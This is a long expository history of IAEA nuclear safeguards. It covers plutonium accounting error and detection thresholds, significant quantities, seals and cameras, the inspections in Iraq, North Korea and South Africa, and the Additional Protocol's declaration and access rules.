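Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships out 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the operator finds 590 kg, then 10 kg is unaccounted for, which is more than enough to raise the possibility of a bomb.

Theft or diversion is only one possible explanation when a plant's nuclear material accounts don't balance. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) lists several others, including scrap that is hard to measure, operator mistakes and powder stuck in equipment. Every measurement also has some error. At a plant that handles liquids and powders, the accounts will practically never balance exactly, even if everyone is honest.

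Inspectors therefore need a threshold for deciding when to investigate a gap between the plutonium recorded and the plutonium measured. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the capacity planned for the Rokkasho plant in Japan, an assumed standard measurement error of 1 per cent equals 80 kg. Even if nothing is missing, the yearly gap will vary around zero, usually by less than 80 kg but sometimes by more. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent of years, inspectors must set the threshold at 1.645 times the standard error, or about 132 kg.

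A real loss of 132 kg would set off this alarm only half the time, because measurement errors would push the figure below the threshold as often as above it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss would have to be another 132 kg larger, or about 263 kg in total (3.29 × 80). That is 33 times the 8 kg that the IAEA reckons a state might need to make a bomb. If the operator took just 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent, so the accounts would give almost no warning.

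The IAEA once used this formula to decide what it could reasonably expect of its accounting. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports that the MIT physicist Marvin Miller applied it to Rokkasho in 1990 and got 246 kg. Lyman fairly criticises the agency for fitting its standard to what the instruments could do, though a stricter standard would not have improved them.

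More frequent stocktaking would help in principle. The same plant processes about 154 kg in a week, and a 1 per cent measurement error on that is only 1.5 kg, so a sudden loss of 8 kg would stand out. Miller made a similar argument for weekly checks. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, so a plant that did one every week would never run. Operators can estimate the material inside the equipment while it is working, but less accurately. A thief could also take a little each week and stay within the measurement error.

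Measurement error is a much smaller problem in most of the nuclear industry. Reactors and stores hold whole fuel assemblies that inspectors can count, so a missing assembly can't be explained as measurement error. Only a few plants in the world handle plutonium in bulk, and in 1972 the IAEA had little experience of them. But these are the plants where a government could take plutonium that is ready for weapons use.

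One example was a factory at Tokaimura, Japan, that started up in 1988 and mixed plutonium into reactor fuel. Powder collected in the sealed boxes used to handle the material, and by 1994 about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for. The operator could measure the powder in place, but only to within about 15 per cent, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. It asked the operator to cut the boxes open. According to Lyman, the operator resisted until an American campaign group made the dispute public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment. In late 1996 it announced that it had reduced the gap to less than 10 kg. The plutonium had apparently been in the boxes all along, but it took years to establish this.

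### How much, and how soon

The purpose of safeguards in INFCIRC/153 is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material. The document gives no figure for either. An IAEA advisory group of outside experts proposed numbers in 1977, as guidelines for planning inspections. Carlson and colleagues give the main values:

| Material | Significant quantity | Target time for detection |
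|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Separated highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |

The times reflect how much work remains before the material could go into a bomb. Spent fuel needs chemical separation and natural uranium needs enrichment, so inspectors have longer to notice that either is missing.

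Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argues that the one-month detection target is too slow. The IAEA itself estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium or uranium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days. Cochran checks this against the Hiroshima bomb and finds that Los Alamos must have made the last uranium parts in nine days or less. Even detection within a week would leave little time for the Board to meet, let alone for diplomacy. But the estimate assumes the worst case, in which the state has already built and tested the rest of its bomb in secret. For any other state, detection after a month could still come in time.

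The IAEA's significant quantities are also disputed. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, written for an American environmental group, propose cutting them to about an eighth, which would lower the figure for plutonium from 8 kg to 1 kg. They point out that the Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kg and estimate that the same design with half as much would still have exploded with the force of a thousand tonnes of TNT. The IAEA's figures are for a country's first bomb and allow for losses in manufacture, so 8 kg is easier to defend for a beginner than for a country with skilled weapons designers. Adopting 1 kg would have made the weakness of the accounts even more obvious, because the undetectable loss in the example would have equalled 263 significant quantities.

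### Seals and cameras

If inspectors can't show by measurement that all the plutonium is still there, they can try to show that nobody has moved it. They measure the contents of a container once and then seal it. The seal can't be opened and closed again without leaving a trace, though it is too weak to keep anyone out. If it is intact on the next visit, the inspectors can rely on the earlier measurement. Where material has to move, cameras record what happens between visits.

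At plants that separate plutonium, inspectors have put seals on tanks of plutonium solution and cameras over the ponds where spent fuel is stored. A camera can also film the fuel on its way to the machine that chops it up, so that the operator can't send an assembly elsewhere unseen. These measures maintain what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is. If a camera fails or a seal breaks, inspectors have to measure the material again, which reintroduces the 1 per cent error.

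Seals and cameras also have limits. Kuperman and colleagues note that a separation plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for cameras to watch them all. Cochran and Paine add that such measures cannot guarantee detection of a carefully planned diversion by the plant's own operators, who know the equipment and have good reason to be near it. INFCIRC/153 calls seals and cameras "complementary" to accounting, and inspectors may install them only where the state has agreed. At the largest plutonium plants they were more than a supplement, because the accounts alone could miss enough plutonium for dozens of bombs.

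Material accounting can still catch losses that other systems miss. In 2005 a pipe at the Thorp plant in Britain leaked a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium into a sealed part of the building. The first sign came from the plant's material accounts, because several safety instruments were not working. By then the leak had been going on for eight months, far too long to meet a one-month detection target.

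### Checking what states declared

All these methods began with a list supplied by the state. Inspectors could check whether the list was accurate and had a fair chance of noticing if a reactor's fuel went missing, but they had much less chance of finding a plant that the state had never listed.

The IAEA knew this. It assumed that a cheating state would divert material from a declared site to a secret plant, and it hoped to see signs of the diversion at the declared site. A completely separate programme, with its own uranium and plants, would produce no such signs. Carlson and colleagues quote a view from the period that an international police force with "inspectors roaming around in sovereign States" was "universally unacceptable". Governments with spies and satellites were expected to find hidden plants and tell the IAEA where to look.

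Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, argues in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the agency always had the legal right to look beyond what states declared. The model agreement covers all material, and its drafters refused to limit inspectors to what states reported. In Rockwood's account, the agency concentrated on declared material at declared plants for twenty years for practical reasons, until Iraq's hidden programme was discovered in 1991. The agreement's text supports this reading, but it also helps to explain the agency's narrower practice. Routine inspectors could enter only agreed points at known plants, and the one procedure for going further began with a request to the state under suspicion.

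## Iraq, North Korea and South Africa, 1991 to 2009

In the early 1990s the IAEA had to look for undeclared nuclear work in three countries. Iraq let inspectors in because it had lost a war. North Korea signed a safeguards agreement, then turned inspectors away when they asked to see two more sites. South Africa had secretly taken its bombs apart and invited inspectors to check.

### The hidden part of Tuwaitha

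Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969. IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), a former IAEA chief inspector, estimates in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these facilities took up not much more than a quarter of the site. Another inspector, Demetrius Perricos, recalls in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from PNNL, an American government laboratory, that his colleagues went under heavy escort to only two or three buildings. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high, meant to protect Tuwaitha from air attack, hid much of the rest of the site.

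Iraq was secretly learning to enrich uranium. The inspectors found nothing wrong with the fuel it had declared because all of it was there. The secret programme had its own supply of nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium, which Iraq had bought abroad or extracted from phosphate ore and never reported.

Garry Dillon and Jacques Baute, who led the IAEA's Iraq team one after the other, accept in *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* that safeguards had failed seriously. They blame the design of the system, not the staff who ran it. This is partly fair, since routine inspectors had no right to enter buildings that Iraq had not listed. But they also say that press reports in the late 1980s should have aroused suspicion, and the IAEA never asked Iraq for a special inspection.

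Iraq's main enrichment method was one the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as too expensive. Machines called calutrons send electrically charged uranium through a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a tighter curve than the uranium-238 atoms, so the two land in separate collectors. Iraq was building two calutron plants, at Tarmiya and Sharqat. Together they would have produced about 20 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one bomb. They would have produced more than three times as much if Iraq had started with uranium already enriched to 4 per cent.

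After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to make a bomb from the safeguarded, highly enriched fuel for its research reactors. Iraqi engineers had one working centrifuge and planned to build 50. By Dillon and Baute's figures, 50 centrifuges would have made only about half a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium a year from natural uranium, but the reactor fuel was already most of the way to weapon grade. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* estimates that the crash programme would have produced one or two bombs, in 1991 at the earliest. With inspections six months apart, Iraq might have removed the fuel and done much of the work before the next inspection.

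### Resolution 687

An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on 3 April by twelve votes to one with two abstentions, set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had fifteen days to declare everything it had that was useful for nuclear weapons. It had to hand over its weapon-usable material, accept immediate inspections and let the inspectors destroy or remove the rest. The IAEA was responsible for the nuclear programme, and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible for chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM could also name other sites for either body to inspect.

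The resolution made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq's acceptance, which came three days later. It also made Iraq's right to sell oil and other goods abroad depend on completing all the disarmament tasks, and left the Council to decide when Iraq had done so. The preamble nevertheless affirmed all UN members' commitment to Iraq's sovereignty.

These powers were much broader than those in a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Kelley (2023), an engineer who took part in the inspections, notes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that Iraq had no say over the inspectors' nationality, their equipment or how long they stayed. The inspectors could go anywhere and question anyone. Dillon and Baute write that the later monitoring plan gave rights of access "far beyond anything that a state would voluntarily concede". In Krasner's terms, this was coercion, and Iraq's formal consent is very little evidence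 of what an undefeated country would accept.

### What the inspectors found and destroyed

In its first declaration, on 18 April, Iraq denied having anything relevant. Its second listed little beyond what the IAEA already knew. When a team of 35 reached Tuwaitha in May, it found that bombs had hit every important building. Iraqi staff had then stripped out the equipment, wrecked some buildings further and scattered rubble to cover the traces. The highly enriched fuel had survived because the Iraqis had moved it to pits on a farm during the bombing. With Iraqi help, the inspectors found this fuel, which the coalition's pilots had never located.

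The IAEA team also visited Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory. It had a huge electricity supply and rows of identical electrical cabinets that made little sense for that purpose. Back at the team's offices, a veteran of the American calutron programme sorted the inspectors' photographs into two piles. One pile showed a hall for enriching uranium to about 5 per cent, and the other showed a smaller hall for enriching it further.

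American reconnaissance photographs showed that Iraqis had dug up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the first inspection team left. The next team tracked the discs to a military camp, where guards kept it out for three days while the equipment disappeared. The inspectors then arrived unannounced at another camp. Guards there also refused them entry, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred lorries carrying calutron parts, some of them uncovered. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists digest of IAEA reports, adds that Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. The Security Council demanded a full declaration, and on 7 July Iraq admitted to enriching uranium but not to seeking a bomb.

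Inspectors found proof of the weapons work in September, when they acted on intelligence and searched two office buildings in Baghdad. At the first, Iraqi officials seized the documents the team had found and returned them about six hours later with some missing. But inspectors had hidden a few papers in their clothes, including a progress report that identified the Al Atheer plant as the centre for building nuclear weapons. At the second building, officials refused to let the team leave the car park with its documents. The inspectors stayed there for several days, with the standoff shown on television, until Iraq let them leave with the documents.

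By early 1994 the IAEA had largely finished dismantling Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, a task for which Resolution 687 had allowed 45 days. According to FAS, it had blown up more than 50,000 square metres of factory floor and destroyed or disabled more than 1,900 pieces of equipment and 600 tons of special alloys. Iraq's last weapon-usable uranium had gone to Russia. Much of what the IAEA destroyed or removed, including the Al Atheer plant, had survived the bombing in the 1991 Gulf War.

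The inspectors learned more after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq feared what he would reveal, so it invited the inspectors back, admitted to the crash programme and led them to a hoard of documents at his chicken farm. Iraq claimed that Kamel had hidden everything from his own government. Dillon and Baute found this unlikely, but the IAEA did not challenge the claim in case Iraq stopped providing information. Iraq's declaration eventually grew from 74 pages to more than 2,000, including appendices.

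In October 1997 the IAEA reported no sign that Iraq had made a nuclear weapon or still had any practical means of making one. It could not rule out hidden documents, spare parts or a small undetected site, and considered it prudent to assume that Iraq had kept some of these. No search of a whole country could have removed that doubt, so the Security Council had to decide how much to tolerate.

### Presidential sites and American spies

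The Council never lifted the sanctions while Saddam Hussein was in power. Iraq also had to satisfy UNSCOM on chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, so finishing the nuclear work alone brought no relief. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, rejected the view that disarmament should be enough to end sanctions. Iraqi leaders therefore had reason to doubt that further co-operation would gain them anything. Ordinary Iraqis, who had no say in their government's conduct, suffered most of the economic damage, although the resolution exempted medicine and allowed food imports.

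In late 1997 Iraq expelled American inspectors and declared a group of presidential compounds off limits. The United States and Britain prepared to bomb. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, flew to Baghdad and on 23 February 1998 signed a memorandum with Tariq Aziz, the Iraqi deputy prime minister. Iraq again promised unrestricted access. Senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors at eight presidential sites, and the UN agreed to respect Iraq's legitimate concerns about security, sovereignty and dignity.

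Inspectors visited all eight sites in March and April. They found largely empty buildings and, outside Baghdad, no documents or computers. The memorandum had established the principle that no place was exempt, but months of argument had given Iraq plenty of time to clear the sites. The inspectors could not tell whether Iraq had removed banned material, ordinary state papers or both.

Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying, and this was partly true. The inspectors needed foreign intelligence to find hidden sites, and much of it came from the United States, which also supplied staff and equipment. In early 1999 American newspapers reported, partly on the word of US officials, that American agents had worked under cover in UNSCOM's teams and used its monitoring equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications, apparently without telling UNSCOM's leaders. Such intercepts could help inspectors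 find concealed weapons, but also help a government that wanted to bomb Iraq or overthrow its leader.

In December 1998 the head of UNSCOM reported that Iraq was still not co-operating fully. UNSCOM left Iraq, and American and British aircraft began four days of bombing on 16 December. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors that day because they depended on UNSCOM for logistics and expected an attack. The IAEA thus lost access partly because of a dispute that was mainly about UNSCOM and non-nuclear weapons.

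Dillon and Baute set out two opposing views of the bombing. One is that it removed the only practical assurance that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. The other is that it prevented the lifting of the oil embargo, which would have given Iraq money to rebuild. Both effects were real, but the outside world could not have known which mattered more without inspectors in Iraq.

The spying affair harmed later inspections elsewhere because it gave governments a documented reason to distrust inspectors. Iran has since alleged that inspections help its attackers. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, whereas UNSCOM had relied on staff lent and paid by governments. The change made the inspectors' loyalties clearer, but they still needed information from national intelligence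 services.

### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

For nearly four years nobody inspected Iraq under the Council's resolutions. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004) recalls that speculation took the place of inspections. Satellite pictures could show a new roof but not what was under it, and defectors could embellish or invent stories that nobody could check.

Inspectors returned in November 2002, as American troops gathered in the region. A new resolution let them interview scientists without Iraqi officials present and take the scientists and their families abroad. These powers reached further into private lives than a normal safeguards agreement allows. They were meant to protect witnesses from their own government, but an engineer who accepted might endanger relatives who stayed behind, and refusing might look like hiding something.

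The IAEA carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites. It examined the main American claims and concluded that some aluminium tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges and that letters about buying uranium from Niger were forgeries. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the Director General, told the Security Council that his staff had found no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme. He asked for more time to finish the work. The inspectors left later that month and the invasion began on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country on behalf of the invading powers, also found no revived nuclear programme.

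Baute credits this accuracy to years of accumulated records and to the IAEA's independence from any one government. He also argues that inspections deterred Iraq from restarting its programme. That may be true of the years up to 1998, but Iraq did not rebuild the programme while the inspectors were away, so sanctions and the earlier destruction of its plants must have done much to prevent a restart.

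### How samples contradicted North Korea's declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 under pressure from the Soviet Union, which made membership a condition for supplying four power reactors. The treaty gave it eighteen months from the start of talks to conclude a safeguards agreement, but the agreement took effect only in April 1992. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, describe a government that saw its compliance as something to trade for inspections of American bases in South Korea and direct talks with Washington.

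In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had about 90 grams. IAEA inspectors made six visits over the next nine months. At the reprocessing plant in Yongbyon they wiped surfaces inside the sealed boxes where staff had handled plutonium, and laboratories analysed the particles.

Plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount of americium in a particle shows how long ago the separation took place. Just under 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 decays in the first year, and about 9 per cent within two years. The share of plutonium-240 indicates how long the fuel was in the reactor, because it rises over that time. The particles came from at least three rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991, using fuel that had spent different lengths of time in the reactor.

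The inspectors could tell from the samples that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. Peh and Park cite an estimate by IAEA officials of 7 to 14 kg, which is roughly one or two significant quantities. The inspectors needed the liquid waste to work out the true figure, because its contents would reflect all the fuel the plant had processed. American satellites had photographed two apparent waste sites that North Korea had tried to disguise, but it refused to let inspectors examine them.

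In February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, requested a special inspection in North Korea. The Board of Governors declared the access "essential and urgent", which obliged North Korea to grant it. North Korea still refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported the breach to the Security Council, which called on the country to comply but imposed no penalty. China, which had a veto, opposed sanctions.

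The 1972 procedure had worked until someone had to compel North Korea to give inspectors access. Kelley counts only two special inspections in the IAEA's history, this request and an uncontroversial one in Romania in 1992, and argues that the agency has effectively forfeited the power by not using it. A right is hard to use if invoking it provokes a crisis, but the request still forced North Korea to choose between disclosure and open refusal, so other governments no longer had to rely on the inspectors' suspicions alone.

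### The freeze of 1994

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT in June 1993, a day before the withdrawal took effect, in return for talks with the United States. It then let inspectors do little more than maintain their cameras and seals. In May 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its working reactor so quickly that the IAEA could no longer reconstruct the fuel's history. Inspectors had wanted to know whether this was the reactor's first load. If it was the second, North Korea could have extracted plutonium from an undeclared first load.

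The United States proposed sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon. A war would probably have been devastating, since Seoul lay within range of North Korean artillery. Former US president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium plants and eventually dismantle them. In return it would receive two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, and fuel oil until they were ready. IAEA inspectors would stay at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze.

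The agreement gave up knowledge of North Korea's past nuclear work in exchange for control over its current work. Inspectors could not look for secret work elsewhere until a significant part of the new reactors was complete. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) records 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the main questions. The IAEA estimated that checking North Korea's original declaration would take three to four years, but North Korea would not discuss a programme for doing so.

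Still, the freeze prevented a good deal of plutonium production. North Korea never completed one reactor that could have made 40 to 50 kg a year, enough for five to ten warheads. The fuel North Korea had unloaded in 1994 stayed in its pond under seal for eight years. The freeze didn't stop work on uranium enrichment, which needs no reactor and which the inspectors were not allowed to look for.

### Withdrawal under Article X

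In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea restarted its plants, began cutting seals and disabling cameras on 22 December, and ordered the inspectors out five days later. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT.

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a departing country to give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council, and to explain which extraordinary events have forced it to leave. The treaty doesn't say who can reject the explanation, or whether a government may leave while it is in breach. North Korea blamed American hostility and claimed its withdrawal took effect at once, because it had already served all but a day of its notice in 1993. Trust & Verify's *Is the Additional Protocol 'Optional'?*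 (2011) notes that nobody had determined whether this was valid.

The legal question had little practical effect. A comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only as long as membership of the NPT, and North Korea acted as though both had ended. Later in 2003 it said it had extracted the plutonium from the fuel that inspectors had watched since 1994. On 9 October 2006 it tested a nuclear device. The explosion was small, but the Security Council then imposed the sanctions it had failed to agree on in 1993.

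Inspectors went back to Yongbyon in July 2007 under a new deal in which North Korea shut down the plants in return for fuel oil and political concessions. That deal also broke down in April 2009, when North Korea expelled the inspectors after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch. It tested a second nuclear device the next month. The inspectors have not returned, and outsiders have relied on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic readings, as Georgia Tech's *What happens when a country seeks to develop a peaceful nuclear energy program?* explains. Even if inspectors returned, they might never be able to establish what happened while they were away.

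Peh and Park argue that the treaty worked in North Korea, because the IAEA's task was to detect cheating and the Security Council's was to respond. Roberts is more critical in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, noting that North Korea was the only one of four prominent cases in which the IAEA itself detected the violations. Both points are sound. Fourteen years passed between the first suspicious samples and the first test, which was ample warning. Other governments used it to delay the bomb for a long time, but they could not offer North Korea enough to make it give up the bomb, or threaten it without consequences they were unwilling to accept.

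North Korea also had unusually little to lose by leaving. It had built its main reactor itself and never received the power reactors that the Soviet Union and then the United States had promised. Article X is more dangerous when a country has used its membership to acquire foreign plants and training. But even a country that depends on foreign fuel may leave if its government thinks it needs a bomb to survive.

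### South Africa's invitation

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Verification of DPRK Nuclear Disarmament*. Kelley counts seven devices. South Africa broke no treaty by building them, because it had not joined the NPT and its limited agreements with the IAEA covered only a few reactors and laboratories. It had secretly dismantled the devices by 1991, and then joined the treaty and put all its nuclear material under safeguards.

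South Africa's declaration listed a large stock of highly enriched uranium, and outside experts correctly inferred a weapons programme from it. The country had no duty to explain where the uranium came from and did not do so for about eighteen months. Meanwhile, IAEA member states asked the agency to verify that the declaration was complete as well as accurate, according to Rockwood's Arms Control Association article. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear bombs and destroyed them.

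The government then went well beyond its legal duty by inviting the IAEA to visit any site connected with the former weapons programme and to request access to others case by case. Kelley, the IAEA's weapons engineer for the investigation, reports that the government granted every request. Both sides had agreed in advance on two restrictions. Inspectors could not ask who abroad had supplied the programme, because the answers might lead to prosecutions, and they could not ask about the aircraft or missiles meant to carry the bombs. Kelley thinks neither restriction prevented the IAEA from reaching a conclusion.

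The work was difficult because South Africa had destroyed its seven devices and most of the weapons records, so inspectors had to rely on the uranium. They compared what the enrichment plants could have produced with what South Africa still held, what it had used and what was in its waste. If the figures matched, little uranium could be missing for a hidden bomb. Accounting for the uranium took hundreds of days of staff time, whereas the weapons investigation took about 30. The inspectors drove hired cars and chose their own hotels.

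South Africa's openness was most useful when inspectors found something unexpected. Samples from a site for testing explosives contained highly enriched uranium, which inspectors traced to a workshop that had handled both enriched and natural uranium, where one had contaminated the other. A similar discovery in Iraq in 1991 would have led to weeks of denial, but in South Africa inspectors could talk to the people who had done the work and see where they had done it.

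Within six months the IAEA had a clear picture of the dismantled programme. It finished checking South Africa's original declaration by 1995 but argued over drums of mixed waste for years. It did not reach its broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use, until 2010. South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under safeguards. This made the technical risk greater than in Iraq, which had lost all its weapon-usable uranium, but other governments trusted South Africa's intentions.

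South Africa's motives explain much of this trust. The fighting in Angola had ended, the Soviet threat had gone and the government was negotiating the end of apartheid. It wanted to end its international isolation, and some critics suspect that it also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a black majority government. Years of sanctions had put pressure on it, so the decision was not entirely free. But disarming offered a believable reward, and the government had decided to do it before any inspector asked.

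### Whether force made inspection work

An advocate of force would most naturally cite Iraq, which underwent the most intrusive inspections of the three countries and ended up with no nuclear programme, while North Korea refused such inspections and built nuclear weapons. Iraq made its fuller declaration of July 1991 after threats from the Security Council, and inspectors returned in 2002 while a foreign army was on its border. Kelley adds that Libya gave up its failing nuclear weapons programme after seeing the invasion of Iraq, although it had also been talking secretly with Britain and the United States.

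Force got inspectors into Iraq, but the government still concealed its weapons work for more than four years after its defeat. South Africa explained its own within months. In Iraq, inspectors learned most from aerial photographs, samples, captured documents and the panic that followed Hussein Kamel's defection. Bombing was a poor substitute for inspections. It missed the enriched uranium, left much of the weapons programme intact and created rubble in which Iraqi staff could hide evidence.

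Force also ended the inspections in 1998 and 2003, and by 2003 the inspectors had reached the correct conclusion about Iraq's nuclear programme. A threat can produce co-operation only if the threatened government believes that co-operating will remove the threat. American policy gave Saddam Hussein good reason to think it would not.

Iraq was unusually easy to coerce in 1991 because it had just lost a war, it had no nuclear weapons, and no permanent member of the Security Council was prepared to protect it. In 1994 the United States had much the same reason to act against North Korea, but did not dare to. The threat of coercion may even have persuaded other governments that they needed a bomb. When NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's earlier disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to attack.

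Even after the discoveries in Iraq, IAEA members did not make wider access compulsory. Kerr and Nikitin (2017) explain in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* that the Additional Protocol gave inspectors more information and shorter notice periods, but only in countries that chose to sign it.

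## The Additional Protocol and access to undeclared sites, 1993 to 2026

Inspectors missed Iraq's calutrons because they checked only what Iraq had reported. In December 1993 the IAEA's staff presented a plan for finding what states did not report. They called it Programme 93+2, after the year it began and the two years they had to produce proposals. The staff had to determine what inspectors could already do and what would need new consent from governments.

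### Measures that needed no new consent

In June 1995 IAEA staff gave the Board of Governors a two-part list of measures. Part 1 contained those the staff believed existing agreements already allowed, and Part 2 contained those that needed additional legal authority. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) records that the Board noted the staff's intention to go ahead with Part 1, while consultations began on Part 2.

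Part 1 mostly meant getting more information from places inspectors could already enter. At a declared enrichment plant, for example, they could wipe surfaces for traces as well as measure the uranium. By the end of June 1997 they had taken first samples at eight enrichment plants in five countries and at 39 hot cells in 26 countries. Hot cells are shielded rooms where staff handle highly radioactive material by remote control. These first samples gave inspectors a record of the traces left by declared work, so that they could spot anything new in later samples. The IAEA also tested unannounced inspections at fuel factories in the United States and Sweden, and equipment that sent readings from nuclear stores by telephone or satellite.

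Part 2 covered entry to places with no declared nuclear material, and information about mines, factories and research. The legal line between the parts was open to dispute. The IAEA holds that since 1992 its Board has required it to check that declarations are complete as well as correct. *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013), a legal commentary, counters that the record of a 1992 meeting the agency relies on shows Board members disagreeing about this. But even on the IAEA's reading, a duty to check for hidden material doesn't give inspectors the right to enter any particular site, and North Korea had refused a special inspection, the only existing procedure for getting further access.

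A committee of delegates from 61 states drafted the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) between July 1996 and April 1997, meeting 26 times in January alone. The Board approved it on 15 May 1997.

The protocol is voluntary because a safeguards agreement is a contract, and the Board can't add duties to it by vote. The Board could only tell the Director General to offer the same text to every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. These states can refuse the protocol, but any that accept it must adopt all the measures in the model. The nuclear-weapon states could choose which measures to adopt.

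### What a state has to declare

The protocol, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' briefing book on the NPT (2026), has eighteen articles and two lists of equipment and activities. A state must send the IAEA an expanded declaration within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force and update it by 15 May each year. The older agreements mainly required states to report nuclear material, while the protocol also requires them to report on the industry around it.

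The state must describe every building on each nuclear site and supply a map. It must report research on the nuclear fuel cycle that the government funds, authorises or controls, even if the research uses no nuclear material. For private research, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report, and only for work on enrichment, plutonium separation and certain kinds of waste. Basic science and medical research are exempt. Research on the bomb itself also falls outside the definition, which lists stages of the fuel cycle.

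Governments exempted uranium mines from safeguards in 1971. The protocol requires them to report where each mine is, whether it is operating and how much it could produce, though they still don't have to keep exact accounts of ore. They must also report stocks of more than ten tonnes of uranium not yet pure enough to require full accounting.

The first of the two lists names fifteen kinds of manufacturing and construction. They include making rotor tubes for centrifuges, assembling electromagnetic separators of the kind Iraq built, producing very pure graphite for reactors, and building hot cells. A factory can do most of this without handling uranium, so material accounting would never detect it.

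The second list covers trade. Every quarter, a state reports its exports of specialised nuclear equipment and where the buyer intends to use it. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm the sale. A government can falsify its own declaration, as Iraq did, but it doesn't control what its suppliers report. The check fails if the supplier has no protocol or is a smuggler, or if the item isn't on the list.

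Mayhew (2023) traces the trade list to January 1993, when IAEA staff recommended that states report exports and imports of specially designed equipment. Mayhew argues that the IAEA should consider updating both lists for newer technology. The Board can update them on the advice of a working group, without renegotiating the protocol.

### Where inspectors can go

The protocol calls its visits complementary access, because they take inspectors to places beyond those that they see on routine inspections. The IAEA "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" what the state has declared. Inspectors therefore can't work their way through every centrifuge workshop each year. Their rights also differ from place to place:

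| Place | When the IAEA may ask to enter | If the state says it can't provide access |
|---|---|---|
| Any building on a nuclear site; declared mines and uranium stocks | Selectively, to check that nothing is undeclared | The protocol offers no alternative |
| A former nuclear plant | To confirm that it is out of use | The protocol offers no alternative |
| Declared research laboratories, listed factories, users of imported equipment | To settle a question or inconsistency in the declaration | The state must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
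| Anywhere else that the IAEA names | To settle a question or inconsistency, by taking environmental samples | The state must try to satisfy the IAEA at a nearby place or by other means |

Inspectors must usually give at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already visiting the site, they need to give only two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. Inspectors who have come to count fuel can therefore ask to see a neighboring building before anyone has much time to empty it. A day is long enough to remove documents or small machines, but not to strip a large plant and clean it thoroughly.

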